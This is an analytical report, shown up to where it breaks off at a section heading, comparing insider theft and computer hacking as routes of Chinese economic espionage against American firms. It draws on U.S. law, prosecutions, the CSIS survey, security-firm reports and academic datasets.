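# Insiders and Hacking in Documented Chinese Economic Espionage, and What the Record Implies for AI Labs

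## What counts as an insider case, a hacking case, or both

Economic espionage means taking a company's or laboratory's secret technical or business information to benefit a foreign state or its agents. People also use the term loosely when the beneficiary is a foreign firm. Public lists and court records describe several hundred cases in which someone took, or nearly took, technology from an American organisation for China's benefit. Some of the thieves were employees who left with their employer's files, some were hackers working from China, and occasionally the two cooperated. Researchers disagree about which route matters most. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that keeps a survey of reported incidents, calls hacking "China's preferred mode of espionage". Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the Information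 Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), writes that insider threats "remain the most damaging vector". Both could be true, since the most common method need not be the most harmful. But part of the disagreement comes from how each writer defines an insider, a hack and a case.

### What the law covers

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a U.S. federal crime. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for the Act set two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

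The Act contains two offences, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2023). Section 1831, economic espionage, applies to a person who knowingly takes a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", meaning an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, requires no foreign beneficiary and carries a maximum of ten years. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. These intent requirements would seem to protect anyone who acquires a secret inadvertently, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*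 (2016) explains. Both sections cover copying, photographing, downloading and knowingly receiving stolen material, whether the defendant is an employee or an outsider. They also cover attempts and conspiracies, so a theft that agents stop at the airport can lead to the same charge as one that succeeds.

Prosecutors sometimes charge thefts backed by the Chinese state only under section 1832. *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition* (Lifhits 2024) gives the example of Yu Xue, who formed a competing company with direct funding and support from China and faced only section 1832 charges. One likely reason is that courts have disagreed about how to read section 1831. A federal court in California read it narrowly in 2010, and a court in New York rejected that reading in 2019. A prosecutor with strong evidence of theft but only an arguable case that it had a foreign beneficiary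 therefore has reason to choose the simpler charge. As a result, a count of only section 1831 cases will miss some state-funded thefts.

Hackers are even harder to count by statute, because prosecutors can charge them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986. In 2014 a grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* described these as the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. Chesney (2014), in *DOJ's Summary of the Charges in the Chinese Economic Cyberespionage Case*, reproduces the list of 31 counts, of which 23 concern computer fraud, six identity theft, one economic espionage, and one trade secret theft. Some of what the officers allegedly took,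 such as a steelworkers' union's emails about trade disputes, would be hard to fit under the definition of a trade secret.

Four years later, prosecutors charged a major hacking case without using the Economic Espionage Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes a group known as APT10 that allegedly broke into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. The charges were conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and aggravated identity theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Red Army Equifax Hackers Indicted* describes a case that included both computer crime and economic espionage charges, brought over the hack of the credit bureau Equifax. A count of Economic Espionage Act cases would therefore include Unit 61398 and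 Equifax but omit APT10, one of the largest technology thefts that American prosecutors have described.

### Who does the taking

Knowing which Chinese service was behind a theft does not settle whether it used insiders, hacking or both. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, works through a central office, provincial departments and municipal bureaus, and American prosecutors have named local branches in indictments. According to ITIF, the Jiangsu department recruited employees of a French aerospace firm and also ran hackers against the same industry. In the years of the best-known cases, the PLA assigned human sources to the Second Department of its General Staff and hacking to the Third Department, which included Unit 61398.

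State-owned companies appear mainly as customers. Subsidiaries of the Pangang Group signed contracts worth $6.2 million and $17.8 million with Walter Liew, a California businessman, for a white-pigment process that used DuPont's secrets. Sometimes a state-owned company had a closer tie to the hackers. According to the indictment that Chesney summarises, Unit 61398 assigned one of its officers to build a "secret" database about the iron and steel industries for a state-owned firm. Private companies can also employ hackers or give them cover. Both APT10 defendants worked for a Tianjin company, Huaying Haitai, and prosecutors say they acted in association with the local MSS bureau.

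China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and Lifhits concludes from the political system as a whole that theft for a "private" Chinese company is equivalent to theft for the government. That view is defensible as an account of where the technology may end up, but it goes too far as a description of who ordered or paid for a theft, and it doesn't account for people who steal for themselves. Klaus Pflugbeil, a Canadian and German national living in China, used an American electric vehicle company's secrets for his own business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Resident of China Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. Whether such a case counts as Chinese espionage depends on how broadly the term is defined.

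Talent programmes, which are Chinese state schemes that offer money and posts to experts abroad, fall somewhere between state and individual action. According to Lifhits, there are hundreds of them at national, local and institutional level. Participants may receive research funds and laboratory space. Some sign contracts that oblige them to transfer intellectual capital to a Chinese institution or to hide the affiliation from their American employer, and they often stay in the United States to keep their access. The best known, the Thousand Talents Program, began in 2008. ITIF cites a 2019 press report that 600 of its recruits worked for American companies, and describes a successor scheme for foreign experts that also seeks senior staff of well-known firms.

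Joining such a programme is lawful in itself, and most of those 600 people never appeared in an indictment. In some theft cases, though, applying gave the applicant a reason to steal. Yu Long, who worked at the United Technologies Research Center, applied to Thousand Talents, and the Chinese side asked for documents to support the claims in his application. He tried to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and agents later arrested him.

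### Four classes of case

Neither the charge nor the sponsor identifies the method, so cases have to be sorted by how the information left its owner, or would have left if the attempt had worked.

In an *insider only* case, a person knowingly misused access that an employer, client or partner had given them, and nobody broke into a computer system from outside. Xiaorong You was a principal engineer at Coca-Cola with access to other companies' formulas for can coatings free of the chemical BPA. According to ITIF, she photographed a computer screen to get around security measures, signed a statement denying that she had kept any secrets, and moved to Eastman Chemical, partly to take more. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

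In an *intrusion only* case, people enter a computer system without authorization, and no insider knowingly helps them. APT10's later campaign is a useful example because it looked so much like ordinary business to the victims. It targeted managed service providers, companies that run other companies' computers remotely. The hackers planted malware on a provider's machines, stole administrators' passwords, and used them to log in to the networks of the provider's clients. They then packed the files they wanted into encrypted archives and sent them out through other victims' computers. Every login after the first break-in could use a genuine password, but the campaign was still an intrusion because the administrators had not given their passwords to anyone.

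A *combined* case involves both an insider and hacking, each contributing to the same theft. American prosecutors allege that in 2013 an officer of the Jiangsu department met Tian Xi, a product manager in the Suzhou office of the French aerospace firm, and that Tian used a USB stick to put the department's malware on the firm's computers. They also allege that the office's IT and security manager told the department how the firm's investigation of the intrusions was going.

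The remaining class, *neither*, covers thefts that involved neither a trusted person nor a computer break-in. In 2004 a Huawei employee entered a trade show in the middle of the night, took the cover off another company's networking device and photographed the circuits. In 2011 Mo Hailong, a director of a Chinese seed company's parent firm, began digging in an Iowa test field where a grower had planted Pioneer's corn seed. The class also includes purchases through a front company that hides the real buyer, and cases where a business partner keeps or reuses material beyond what a contract allows. But if the partner places someone inside the victim's offices or systems and that person steals, it is an insider case.

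### The hard borders

Nearly every modern insider uses a computer, so computer use alone does not make someone a hacker. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a research company in the Los Angeles area, admitted transferring more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices, according to Local News Matters' *U.S.-China citizen from San Jose pleads guilty to stealing missile defense secrets* (2025). Xiaoqing Zheng of General Electric hid files inside other files before emailing them to a personal account, which took some technical skill. Both engineers are insiders because they started from access that their employers had given them. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2021 in Van Buren v. United States. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split on Meaning of "Exceeds Authorized Access"*, employees can break the anti-hacking law by going into folders or databases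 that are off limits to them, but not merely by having a bad motive for opening files that their work entitles them to open.

The insider class should be wider than that ruling. *China Citizen Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of a Software Company* (2004), a press release, concerns Yan Ming Shan, an employee of the oil company PetroChina. Under an agreement with PetroChina, a customer, the Californian software firm 3DGeo took Shan on for several months to train on its software. Shan pleaded guilty to gaining unauthorised access to 3DGeo's computers. The charge sounds like hacking, but Shan's opportunity came from the training place 3DGeo had provided. Counting Shan as an insider reserves the combined class for cases that also involved an outside intruder.

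The opposite mistake is to count the victims of deception as insiders. Mainstream definitions are broad enough to include them. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers harm that a person with authorised access does "wittingly or unwittingly", and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's revised guide still includes negligence and unintentional acts. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from INSA, an association of intelligence and security organisations, gives phishing scams as an example of an unintentional insider threat. (A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to get the reader to open a link or file, or give up a password.) This breadth makes sense for a security manager, because training and monitoring help against both carelessness and betrayal.

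In this report, an employee who is tricked into helping hackers is not an insider, and the case is an intrusion. Operation Aurora, the theft of Google's source code that the company disclosed in 2010, began when an employee clicked a link in a message. Hackers working with the MSS's Hainan department registered look-alike web domains and invented online profiles so that their emails would pass as genuine. If everyone who fell for such a message counted as an insider, much of the hacking record would become combined cases even though no additional person had betrayed an employer, which would ruin a comparison of the two methods.

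The same test settles some less central questions. Former employees who pass on what they learned or kept in confidence count as insiders, so the DuPont theft is an insider case even though Liew, who sold the process, was an outsider. A hacking case does not become a combined one when the hackers' helper had no position at the victim firm. Su Bin, the businessman in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’*, conspired with hackers against companies that had never given him access. Suspicion alone does not change how a case is classified. The FBI thought that unidentified people inside the seed companies had told Mo where the test fields were, and Google looked into whether staff at its China office had assisted Aurora. If these suspicions had been confirmed, the corn case would count as an insider case and Aurora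 as a combined one. Some cases are probably in the simpler classes only because investigators never found an accomplice.

### Where the cases come from

Incident lists, such as the CSIS survey, draw on press stories, official statements and court filings. They are broad enough to include intrusions for which nobody was charged, but they give little detail. The CSIS entry on Shan is a single sentence that mentions the unauthorised access but not PetroChina. One entry may cover one engineer or a campaign against dozens of firms, and the same event can be listed twice. This seems to have happened with a theft of Space Shuttle data from NASA networks, which appears in identical words under April 2005 and April 2006.

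Court records are much better evidence of method. An indictment or trial can show what access a defendant had, how many files they copied to which device, and who was waiting to receive them. Researchers have used these records to build datasets of prosecutions, and the U.S. Department of Justice has published a compilation of China-related criminal cases from January 2018 onwards. But the records only cover cases in which investigators could name a suspect and a government was willing to bring charges publicly. Many of the hacking indictments also remain accusations that have not been tested in court, because the defendants live in China.

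Security firms' reports start with evidence from the victim's network, such as malware, stolen passwords and the addresses that received the data. They can document a campaign years before any indictment, or without one. McAfee identified a series of intrusions into oil companies that had been under way since 2008, and named it Night Dragon. Data from at least one company went to China, but the Chinese state's role remained unknown. A security firm would find no trace of an engineer photographing a screen. And if it had found the malware on an office computer in Suzhou, it would not necessarily have learned that a product manager had carried it in. Each kind of source misses some thefts more than others, and this selection effect influences every share of cases calculated from them.

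## The view that hacking is the main method

The view that hacking is the main method rests mostly on incident lists and security firms' reports. The CSIS survey is the most useful list to start with because it covers both hackers and human spies, and CSIS says explicitly which it thinks China prefers.

### The CSIS survey

CSIS collected 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to February 2023. The list excludes spying on other countries, spying on American firms and people inside China, attempts to smuggle weapons or controlled technology, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits that American companies had brought against Chinese entities. CSIS sorted the incidents into military, political and commercial espionage, and covert influence, and noted that many fit more than one category.

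An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, covered 152 incidents up to 2020. Both editions base their percentages on the incidents in which the researchers could identify the actor and the intent.

| | Earlier edition (152 incidents) | Later edition (224 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military or government employees | 45% | 49% |
| Private Chinese citizens | 30% | 41% |
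| Non-Chinese actors | 33% | 10% |
| Sought military technology | 38% | 29% |
| Sought commercial technology | 48% | 54% |
| Sought information on civilian agencies or politicians | 14% | 17% |
| Involved cyber espionage | no figure | 46% |

The 46% seems to come from a separate list of hacking incidents at the end of the later edition. CSIS says the list has 104 entries, and 104 is 46% of 224. CSIS describes these as incidents from the last ten years, but the list runs from 2003 to 2022, so the 46% applies to almost the whole period of the survey.

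Hacking accounts for less than half of the CSIS entries, but it could still be the most common single method, which would support calling it China's preferred mode of espionage. Insiders at companies account for only part of the other 54%, which also includes the balloon, the stalking of Chinese dissidents in the United States, and academics who concealed Chinese funding. CSIS gives no separate share for insiders. Counting entries rather than victims also lowers hacking's share, since the entry for February 2013 alone covers 115 American victims of one PLA unit. On the other hand, some of the hacking entries did not involve stealing technology. In one, hackers stole $20 million in COVID-19 relief funds.

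The shares for actors are weaker evidence about method than they might seem, because a PLA hacker and an MSS officer who recruits engineers are both government employees. These shares also changed between editions in a way that new incidents alone can't easily explain. Incidents with non-Chinese actors fell from a third of 152, or about 50, to a tenth of 224, or about 22. The earlier shares add up to 108%, so the researchers must have counted some incidents under two types of actor, such as a Chinese officer and the American he recruited. The later shares add up to 100%, so CSIS probably began assigning each incident to a single type. If so, the incidents with recruited Americans are still in the record but are counted under another type.

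CSIS calls its own list "more anecdotal than we would like". The list shows only that reporters and officials have described a great deal of Chinese hacking. The details of the large campaigns are stronger evidence that hacking is the main method.

### Campaigns that began with an email

The fullest public record concerns Unit 61398, the PLA unit whose officers American prosecutors charged in 2014. *APT1* (2013), a report by the security company Mandiant, draws on the company's investigations of break-ins and identifies 141 organisations in 20 industries that had been hacked since 2006 by a group Mandiant called APT1 ("advanced persistent threat"). Mandiant traced the group to networks in the Shanghai district where Unit 61398 has its headquarters. It also observed the hackers logging in to their own equipment 1,905 times, and in 97% of those sessions they used Shanghai IP addresses and computers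 set to simplified Chinese.

The hackers usually started with spear phishing, which means sending phishing emails written for particular recipients. They opened free email accounts under the names of people the recipient would know, such as a colleague or the company's lawyer, and sent a file or a link to one. In April 2012 they tried this on Mandiant's own employees, with an email about a press release that appeared to come from the chief executive. Nobody clicked, but the file would have installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control the computer. At other organisations the hackers went on to collect passwords, move to more computers, compress the files they wanted and send them out, and they later returned to take more.

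In the 91 cases where Mandiant could measure it, the hackers had access for an average of 356 days, and in one case for four years and ten months. They took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, price documents and executives' emails, including 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months. Mandiant's total of "hundreds of terabytes" is a less certain estimate, because the hackers deleted their archives after sending them and normal use of the computers usually overwrote the remaining traces.

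The 2014 indictment describes six victims in more detail. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one officer stole design specifications for pipes and pipe supports from Westinghouse in 2010, while Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China. Another took thousands of files from the solar company SolarWorld, including information about its production lines, its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute. From the other four victims, hackers allegedly stole emails, employees' passwords and lists of computers. Much of this would have helped a Chinese company in a negotiation or a lawsuit, but would not have shown it how to make the victims' products. Mandiant saw technical material stolen from many more organisations, so these six victims may not be typical. Still, the number of firms a group broke into is a poor guide to how much technology it obtained.

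The campaign that prosecutors attribute to the MSS's Hainan department is better evidence on that point. The Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* describes attempts between 2011 and 2018 to hack dozens of companies, universities and government bodies in the United States and 11 other countries. It alleges that three MSS officers managed hackers and linguists through a front company, Hainan Xiandun, and that staff at a university in Hainan helped run the company's payroll and gave it a mailing address.

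These hackers also began with deceptive emails. Once they had one employee's password, they sometimes used that account to deceive others in the organisation. They uploaded stolen files to Dropbox accounts so that the traffic would look like an employee's ordinary use of the service. Prosecutors say the hackers took technology for submersibles and autonomous vehicles, formulas for specialty chemicals, and genetic-sequencing technology and data. At universities and research institutes, they targeted work on Ebola, HIV and other infectious diseases. Some of the stolen information concerned railway contracts that Chinese state-owned companies hoped to win, but most of what prosecutors list is technical, and they say it would have let the recipients skip long and expensive research.

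### Campaigns that went through suppliers

Deceiving the staff of each victim takes time. Hackers can avoid some of that work by breaking into a company that many others depend on.

APT10 allegedly ran two campaigns. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the first began around 2006 and accounts for the 45-plus companies and agencies mentioned above, in at least 12 American states. Prosecutors list thefts from two NASA centres and at least 15 companies, seven of them in aviation, space or satellites. They allege unauthorised access at more than 25 other companies but don't describe what, if anything, the hackers took. The 45-plus figure therefore appears to combine thefts with break-ins that may have yielded nothing. The group also allegedly stole personal details of more than 100,000 Navy personnel, which matters for national security but isn't economic espionage.

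The second campaign, against the service providers, began around 2014. Breaking into a single provider could give the hackers access to companies in a dozen industries. One provider with offices in New York had clients in fields as different as medical equipment and oil exploration. The affected clients were in at least 12 countries and included a global financial institution, a biotechnology company, a mining company and three manufacturers.

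APT41 used software suppliers in a similar way. The Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* describes indictments from 2019 and 2020 against five Chinese hackers over intrusions at more than 100 organisations in the United States and abroad. In some cases they allegedly broke into a software company and altered its code, which helped them get into its customers' computers. They also used publicly known flaws. They took source code, customer data, business information and code-signing certificates. Software makers use these certificates to show that a program is theirs, so a hacker who steals one can make malicious software look genuine.

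Not all of this hacking was for the Chinese state. The same people allegedly stole virtual goods from video game companies, extorted money with ransomware, and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Prosecutors charged them with racketeering, computer fraud and other crimes, but not with economic espionage. The 100 victims therefore show how many organisations a small group can break into, but the number that lost technology to China must be smaller.

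In 2022 the security company Cybereason described another campaign and attributed it, with "moderate-to-high" confidence, to the same group, which it calls Winnti. Cybereason's *Operation CuckooBees* says that the hackers had been inside technology and manufacturing companies in North America, Europe and Asia, undetected, since at least 2019. The investigation began after a company mentioned a possible intrusion in April 2021 while Cybereason was trying to win its business, according to CBS News' *Chinese hackers took trillions in intellectual property from about 30 multinational companies*. Investigators found malware made up of several interdependent parts, with some of it hidden in a Windows logging feature. Such hackers often get in through ordinary weaknesses. Cybereason (2022), a press release, mentions systems without security updates, forgotten accounts, and logins that needed only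 a password.

The hackers took blueprints, formulas and manufacturing data. Cybereason's chief executive, Lior Div, told CBS News that these included designs for fighter jets, helicopters and missiles, and information about drugs for diabetes, obesity and depression. Cybereason put the amount taken at hundreds of gigabytes in its blog post but "likely" thousands in its press release. Div's claim that the losses run to trillions of dollars is even less well supported, since he offered no calculation and Cybereason itself acknowledged that the economic impact is hard to determine. The investigation does establish that a group could take engineering files from companies for two years or more before the companies found out.

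### The argument from scale

These campaigns support an argument that doesn't depend on counting incidents, which is that a hacking unit can steal from many companies, while an insider can normally take only what one employer has. Xiaorong You, the Coca-Cola engineer who stole coating formulas, had to change jobs before she could take secrets from a second company. Hacking units don't have this limit because their costs are different.

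Most of the cost of a hacking programme comes before the first theft. Mandiant estimated that Unit 61398 employed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people and had more than 1,000 servers. It also thought the hackers would have needed linguists, malware writers, and industry experts who could turn a request for information into instructions. A private Chinese company that wanted a single formula would probably do better to hire someone who knew it than to make such a large investment. But once a state has built such an organisation, an additional victim costs little. In January 2011 Unit 61398 broke into at least 17 new organisations in ten industries, and Mandiant inferred that it was still stealing from earlier victims.

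Each intrusion can also make later ones easier. Besides technical files, the CuckooBees hackers collected employees' passwords and descriptions of their victims' networks, which would be useful for another attack. In 2011 hackers broke into RSA, a company whose SecurID tokens help other organisations check who is logging in. According to CSIS, the hackers used what they stole in later attacks. By contrast, an engineer who leaves with a chemical formula doesn't help the buyer get into other companies.

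Hacking is also less risky for the thief. Hackers can do everything from China, while an insider in the United States has to get the material past an employer and, quite often, past agents at an airport. When prosecutors announced the APT41 charges, all five Chinese hackers were still at large in China, and the only arrests were of two businessmen in Malaysia who had allegedly worked with them. Indictments may embarrass the Chinese government and stop hackers from travelling, but they do little to stop the hacking. By contrast, Yanjun Xu, the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, had been trying to recruit experts from American aviation companies.

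Finally, the Chinese state has many hackers. FBI Director Christopher Wray said in 2022 that there were thousands of government hackers and contractors across China, in "pretty much every major city". In 2023, according to Semafor, he told a House committee that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of those staff worked only on China. Wray did not publicly explain how the FBI arrived at the ratio, and some of those hackers presumably target foreign governments or dissidents rather than companies. Even so, a fraction of the hackers could attack more companies than recruiters could place people in.

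The argument is persuasive about how much hackers can reach, but weaker on what they gain. Mandiant acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of who received the stolen files or how they used them. In its best example, hackers read the emails of executives at a commodities supplier for two and a half years, and during that time China reportedly negotiated a double-digit percentage cut in the price of one of the supplier's main products. Mandiant allowed that this might be a coincidence. Div pointed out that rebuilding a missile takes hundreds of pieces of information, which the thieves must collect in a particular way. Hackers with access to an entire network are well placed to find all those pieces, perhaps better placed than one engineer. But the remark also implies that stealing a terabyte of files is not enough to build a missile.

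The largest campaigns may be unusual too. *Here to stay*, a study by the German China-research institute MERICS, cites a European database that attributes 240 attacks with 1,120 victims to China between 2005 and 2023, or fewer than five victims per attack. The true average is probably higher, because the database depends on public reports and investigators rarely find every victim, but the argument from hacking's scale still depends heavily on a few groups.

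### Who holds the view, and how firmly

CSIS says without qualification that hacking is the main method, and Wray came close to saying so. According to Fortune (2022), he told business leaders in London that China "sees cyber as the pathway to cheat and steal on a massive scale". Other writers who emphasise hacking are more careful. MERICS calls it "a major illegal way" for China to get critical technology, which allows for other major ways, and the study also cites former employees accused of taking secrets from Samsung and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

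Jensen (2023), a senior fellow at CSIS, took a similar position in *How the Chinese Communist Party Uses Cyber Espionage*, testimony to a House subcommittee. Jensen used a dataset of publicly documented cyber campaigns between states. It attributes 114 campaigns to China from 2000 to 2020, 90 of them for espionage, compared with 69 espionage campaigns for Russia. Only 32 of China's 90 targeted private organisations, most often in information technology, health care and energy, so counting all Chinese cyber espionage would greatly overstate the part aimed at companies. The dataset contains no insider cases to compare with those 32. Jensen also told the subcommittee that, in many cases, Chinese hackers work alongside human sources to steal from American firms.

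Many of the strongest official statements compare China's hacking with that of other countries, not with China's use of insiders. Wray said that China's hacking programme was bigger than that of every other major country combined, and that China had stolen more personal and corporate data from Americans than all other nations together. A speaker at a House China Select Committee hearing in 2024 repeated the comparison and credited it to the FBI. MeriTalk reported that American intelligence agencies called China the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks in their 2025 assessment, and ExecutiveGov reported that in 2026 they placed China and Russia together as the most persistent. These statements could all be true even if insiders took more technology than hackers did.

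Prosecutors have been more cautious about naming a main method. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, his 2018 speech on the APT10 charges, Rosenstein said that China was involved in more than 90% of the economic espionage cases the Justice Department had brought over seven years. He was the department's second-highest official, announcing one of its largest hacking cases, and had good reason to stress hacking. But he described hackers working from China and Chinese nationals recruited to steal from foreign companies as two routes to the same goal, without ranking them.

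## The view that insiders are the main method

Several researchers rank insiders above hacking as a route for Chinese economic espionage. Most of their evidence comes from court records, which tend to describe a named person, an employer and a set of files. They make two separate claims: that insiders are the most common route, and that insiders do the most harm.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 incidents of foreign economic espionage and calls employees the "key vector". *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (Eftimiades) draws on 595 cases and reports that the most common Chinese method of spying uses company employees. Two narrower studies look at the thieves' relationship to their victims. *The Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (Priebe, 2014) analyses prosecutions for trade secret theft, and a study by the CERT Insider Threat Center, a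 research group at Carnegie Mellon University, examines insiders who stole for a foreign beneficiary.

| | Size | What it includes | Evidence on method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and Tadepalli | 164 incidents, 1995–2024 | Foreign theft of American firms' business secrets, prosecuted or not | A label for each incident, cyber or not, but no totals in the text |
| Eftimiades | 595 cases by 2020 | Intelligence gathering with the Chinese Communist Party's approval or help | A ranking without percentages |
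| Priebe | All section 1832 prosecutions, 1996–2011 | Trade secret theft for anyone's benefit, foreign or domestic | The defendant's employment status at the victim company |
| CERT Insider Threat Center | A selection from hundreds of insider cases | Insiders only | No comparison with hacking |

INSA makes the related argument that foreign adversaries have turned increasingly to human sources as American cyber defences have improved. Such a shift could be happening even if hacking were still the more common method.

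### Kao and Tadepalli's 164 incidents

The economists Kao and Tadepalli built their collection to measure what happens to a company after a theft. They searched a database of court records for the two sections of the Economic Espionage Act and checked about 3,000 pages on Justice Department websites. They then added cases from existing lists, including the CSIS survey, and from their own search of news stories, company statements and security firms' websites. Their collection therefore depends less on prosecutors' decisions than a list of convictions would. China accounts for 129 of the 164 incidents, or 79%.

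They define economic espionage as the theft of a firm's proprietary economic information, such as a formula or a price list. They leave out thefts of customer data alone, such as emails or passwords, because a firm's advantage over its competitors doesn't depend on that data. This rule suits a study of economic espionage, but it excludes some hacks that a general list of incidents would include.

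Kao and Tadepalli describe two cases at length, and both involve insiders. Janice Capener ran operations at the Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, and gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, downloaded secrets onto a thumb drive after accepting a vice-president's job at the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese company. Agents arrested Lee before he could deliver them. Kao and Tadepalli consider Lee's method, downloading files while expecting to take a job in China, representative of many cases.

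Later, when the economists ask whether victims hire fewer Chinese scientists after a theft, they write that the "key vector for espionage is employees of the targeted firm." They had labelled each incident as cyber or not, so they could have supported this with a count. But the labels appear only as colours on a timeline, red for incidents that were primarily cyber and blue for the rest, and the text gives no total for either.

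Even a count of the blue incidents would not give the number of insiders, because it would include thefts that involved neither an insider nor a hacker, such as the digging in Iowa cornfields. With only two labels, a case that involved both an insider and a hacker also has to go in one group or the other.

The collection also gives little weight to large hacking campaigns. Kao and Tadepalli could identify victims in 130 incidents and found 142 different firms among them, little more than one per incident. Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 alone covers 141 organisations. Most of those can't be among the 142 firms, so the collection must either treat the campaign as a handful of incidents or leave most of its victims unidentified. One of the economists' methods for identifying victims also works better for insiders. When a court filing withheld the victim's name, they sometimes used LinkedIn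 to find where the suspect worked at the time, which can identify an engineer's employer but not a company that a hacker broke into from Shanghai.

Other features of the data fit the insider view. The economists could link only 27 incidents to a publicly traded company suspected of benefiting, partly because many of the thieves planned to start their own business or supply a small one. That sounds more like engineers changing careers than a hacking unit working through a list of targets. The mix of industries also fits this view. Semiconductor makers appear ten times, makers of plastics and resins six times and paint makers five times, but computer programming and data services only three times. Information technology was among the most common targets in Jensen's list of Chinese hacking campaigns against private organisations. These numbers are small, but they suggest that many of the 164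 thefts were by people who worked with materials and manufacturing processes.

Insiders probably do outnumber hackers in this collection, partly because the economists who built it counted incidents instead of victims and started from a law that prosecutors use mostly against individuals.

### Eftimiades's database

The largest of these collections is the database of Nicholas Eftimiades, who published a book on Chinese intelligence operations in 1994. It grew from 595 cases in 2020 to more than 850 by 2025, according to *Chinese Espionage, Operations, and Tactics, Second Edition* (Phillips, 2025), a review of Eftimiades's latest book by a former chief of the CIA's China operations.

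The database seems to cover more than economic espionage. Eftimiades's recent examples of improving tradecraft include the case of Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who passed American government secrets to Chinese intelligence. Still, most cases concern technology. In 435 of the 595 cases (73%), the target was a technology or type of information that Chinese policy documents name as a goal. Aerospace accounts for 116 cases and information technology for 113.

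Eftimiades's summary of the study describes the predominant tradecraft as one that "uses company employees to access restricted technology and trade secrets". It gives no percentage and doesn't make clear whose employees these are. Eftimiades attributes about 23% of the espionage to people who work for Chinese state-owned enterprises. If one of them bought an export-controlled component through a front company, a company employee would have obtained restricted technology without help from anyone inside the American supplier. The phrase could therefore cover employees of the beneficiary as well as employees of the victim.

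The summary also does not say whether the database counts hacks as cases. It mostly describes human sources: entrepreneurs, researchers, expatriates and ordinary citizens, many of whom have little training and do not use encrypted messages or dead drops (hidden places where spies leave material for each other). If the database excludes hacking, the finding shows only that employees are more common than other human sources, which is compatible with CSIS's view that China prefers to hack. If it includes hacking, the finding is the broadest evidence that employees outnumber hackers, but without percentages the size of the gap is unknown.

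Phillips also reports the new edition's claim that the MSS has become more aggressive under Xi Jinping, approaching people through social media and offering them money. This is evidence that China is working harder to recruit people, but it does not show that recruits now obtain more technology than hackers do.

### What prosecutions can and cannot show

A charge usually explains how the defendant got the material, so prosecutions should be a good source on method. Priebe's master's thesis examined every section 1832 prosecution from 1996 to 2011 and recorded whether the defendant worked for the victim. But section 1832 does not require a foreign beneficiary, and Kao and Tadepalli, citing earlier research, point out that most corporate espionage cases involve domestic competitors and no foreign country. The share of employees among all section 1832 defendants therefore mainly describes Americans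 stealing from American companies. The thesis's data also end three years before the United States first charged state hackers, so they could not include any such cases.

The CERT Insider Threat Center studied cases in which current or former employees, contractors or business partners had taken source code, formulas, drawings or plans for a foreign entity. A company can learn from such a study how these people behave and how to reduce the risk. But because the study includes only insiders, it can't show how common they are among thieves.

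Two Justice Department figures can also look like evidence for the insider view. The department published them in connection with its China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions that ran from 2018 to 2022. It said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of all trade secret theft cases had at least some connection to China.

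Both percentages describe who would benefit, not the method used. If eight of ten economic espionage cases allege a benefit to China, the figure is 80% whether the defendants are engineers with thumb drives or army officers breaking into networks from Shanghai. The charges against Unit 61398 and those against Xiaoqing Zheng of General Electric (GE) both count towards the 80% because both include economic espionage. The APT10 case counts towards neither figure because prosecutors did not use the Economic Espionage Act. If they charged all Chinese hacking that way, it could double without changing either percentage.

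The two percentages also measure different things. Every section 1831 case has a foreign beneficiary, so the 80% means China is by far the most common one. The 60% covers trade secret theft in general, but "some connection" is a loose test that a job offer from a Chinese company might satisfy. This may partly explain why the 60% is hard to reconcile with the research that found mostly domestic cases. Rosenstein's figure of more than 90% and Kao and Tadepalli's 79% are also estimates of China's share of the cases.

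### Three ways for an insider to steal

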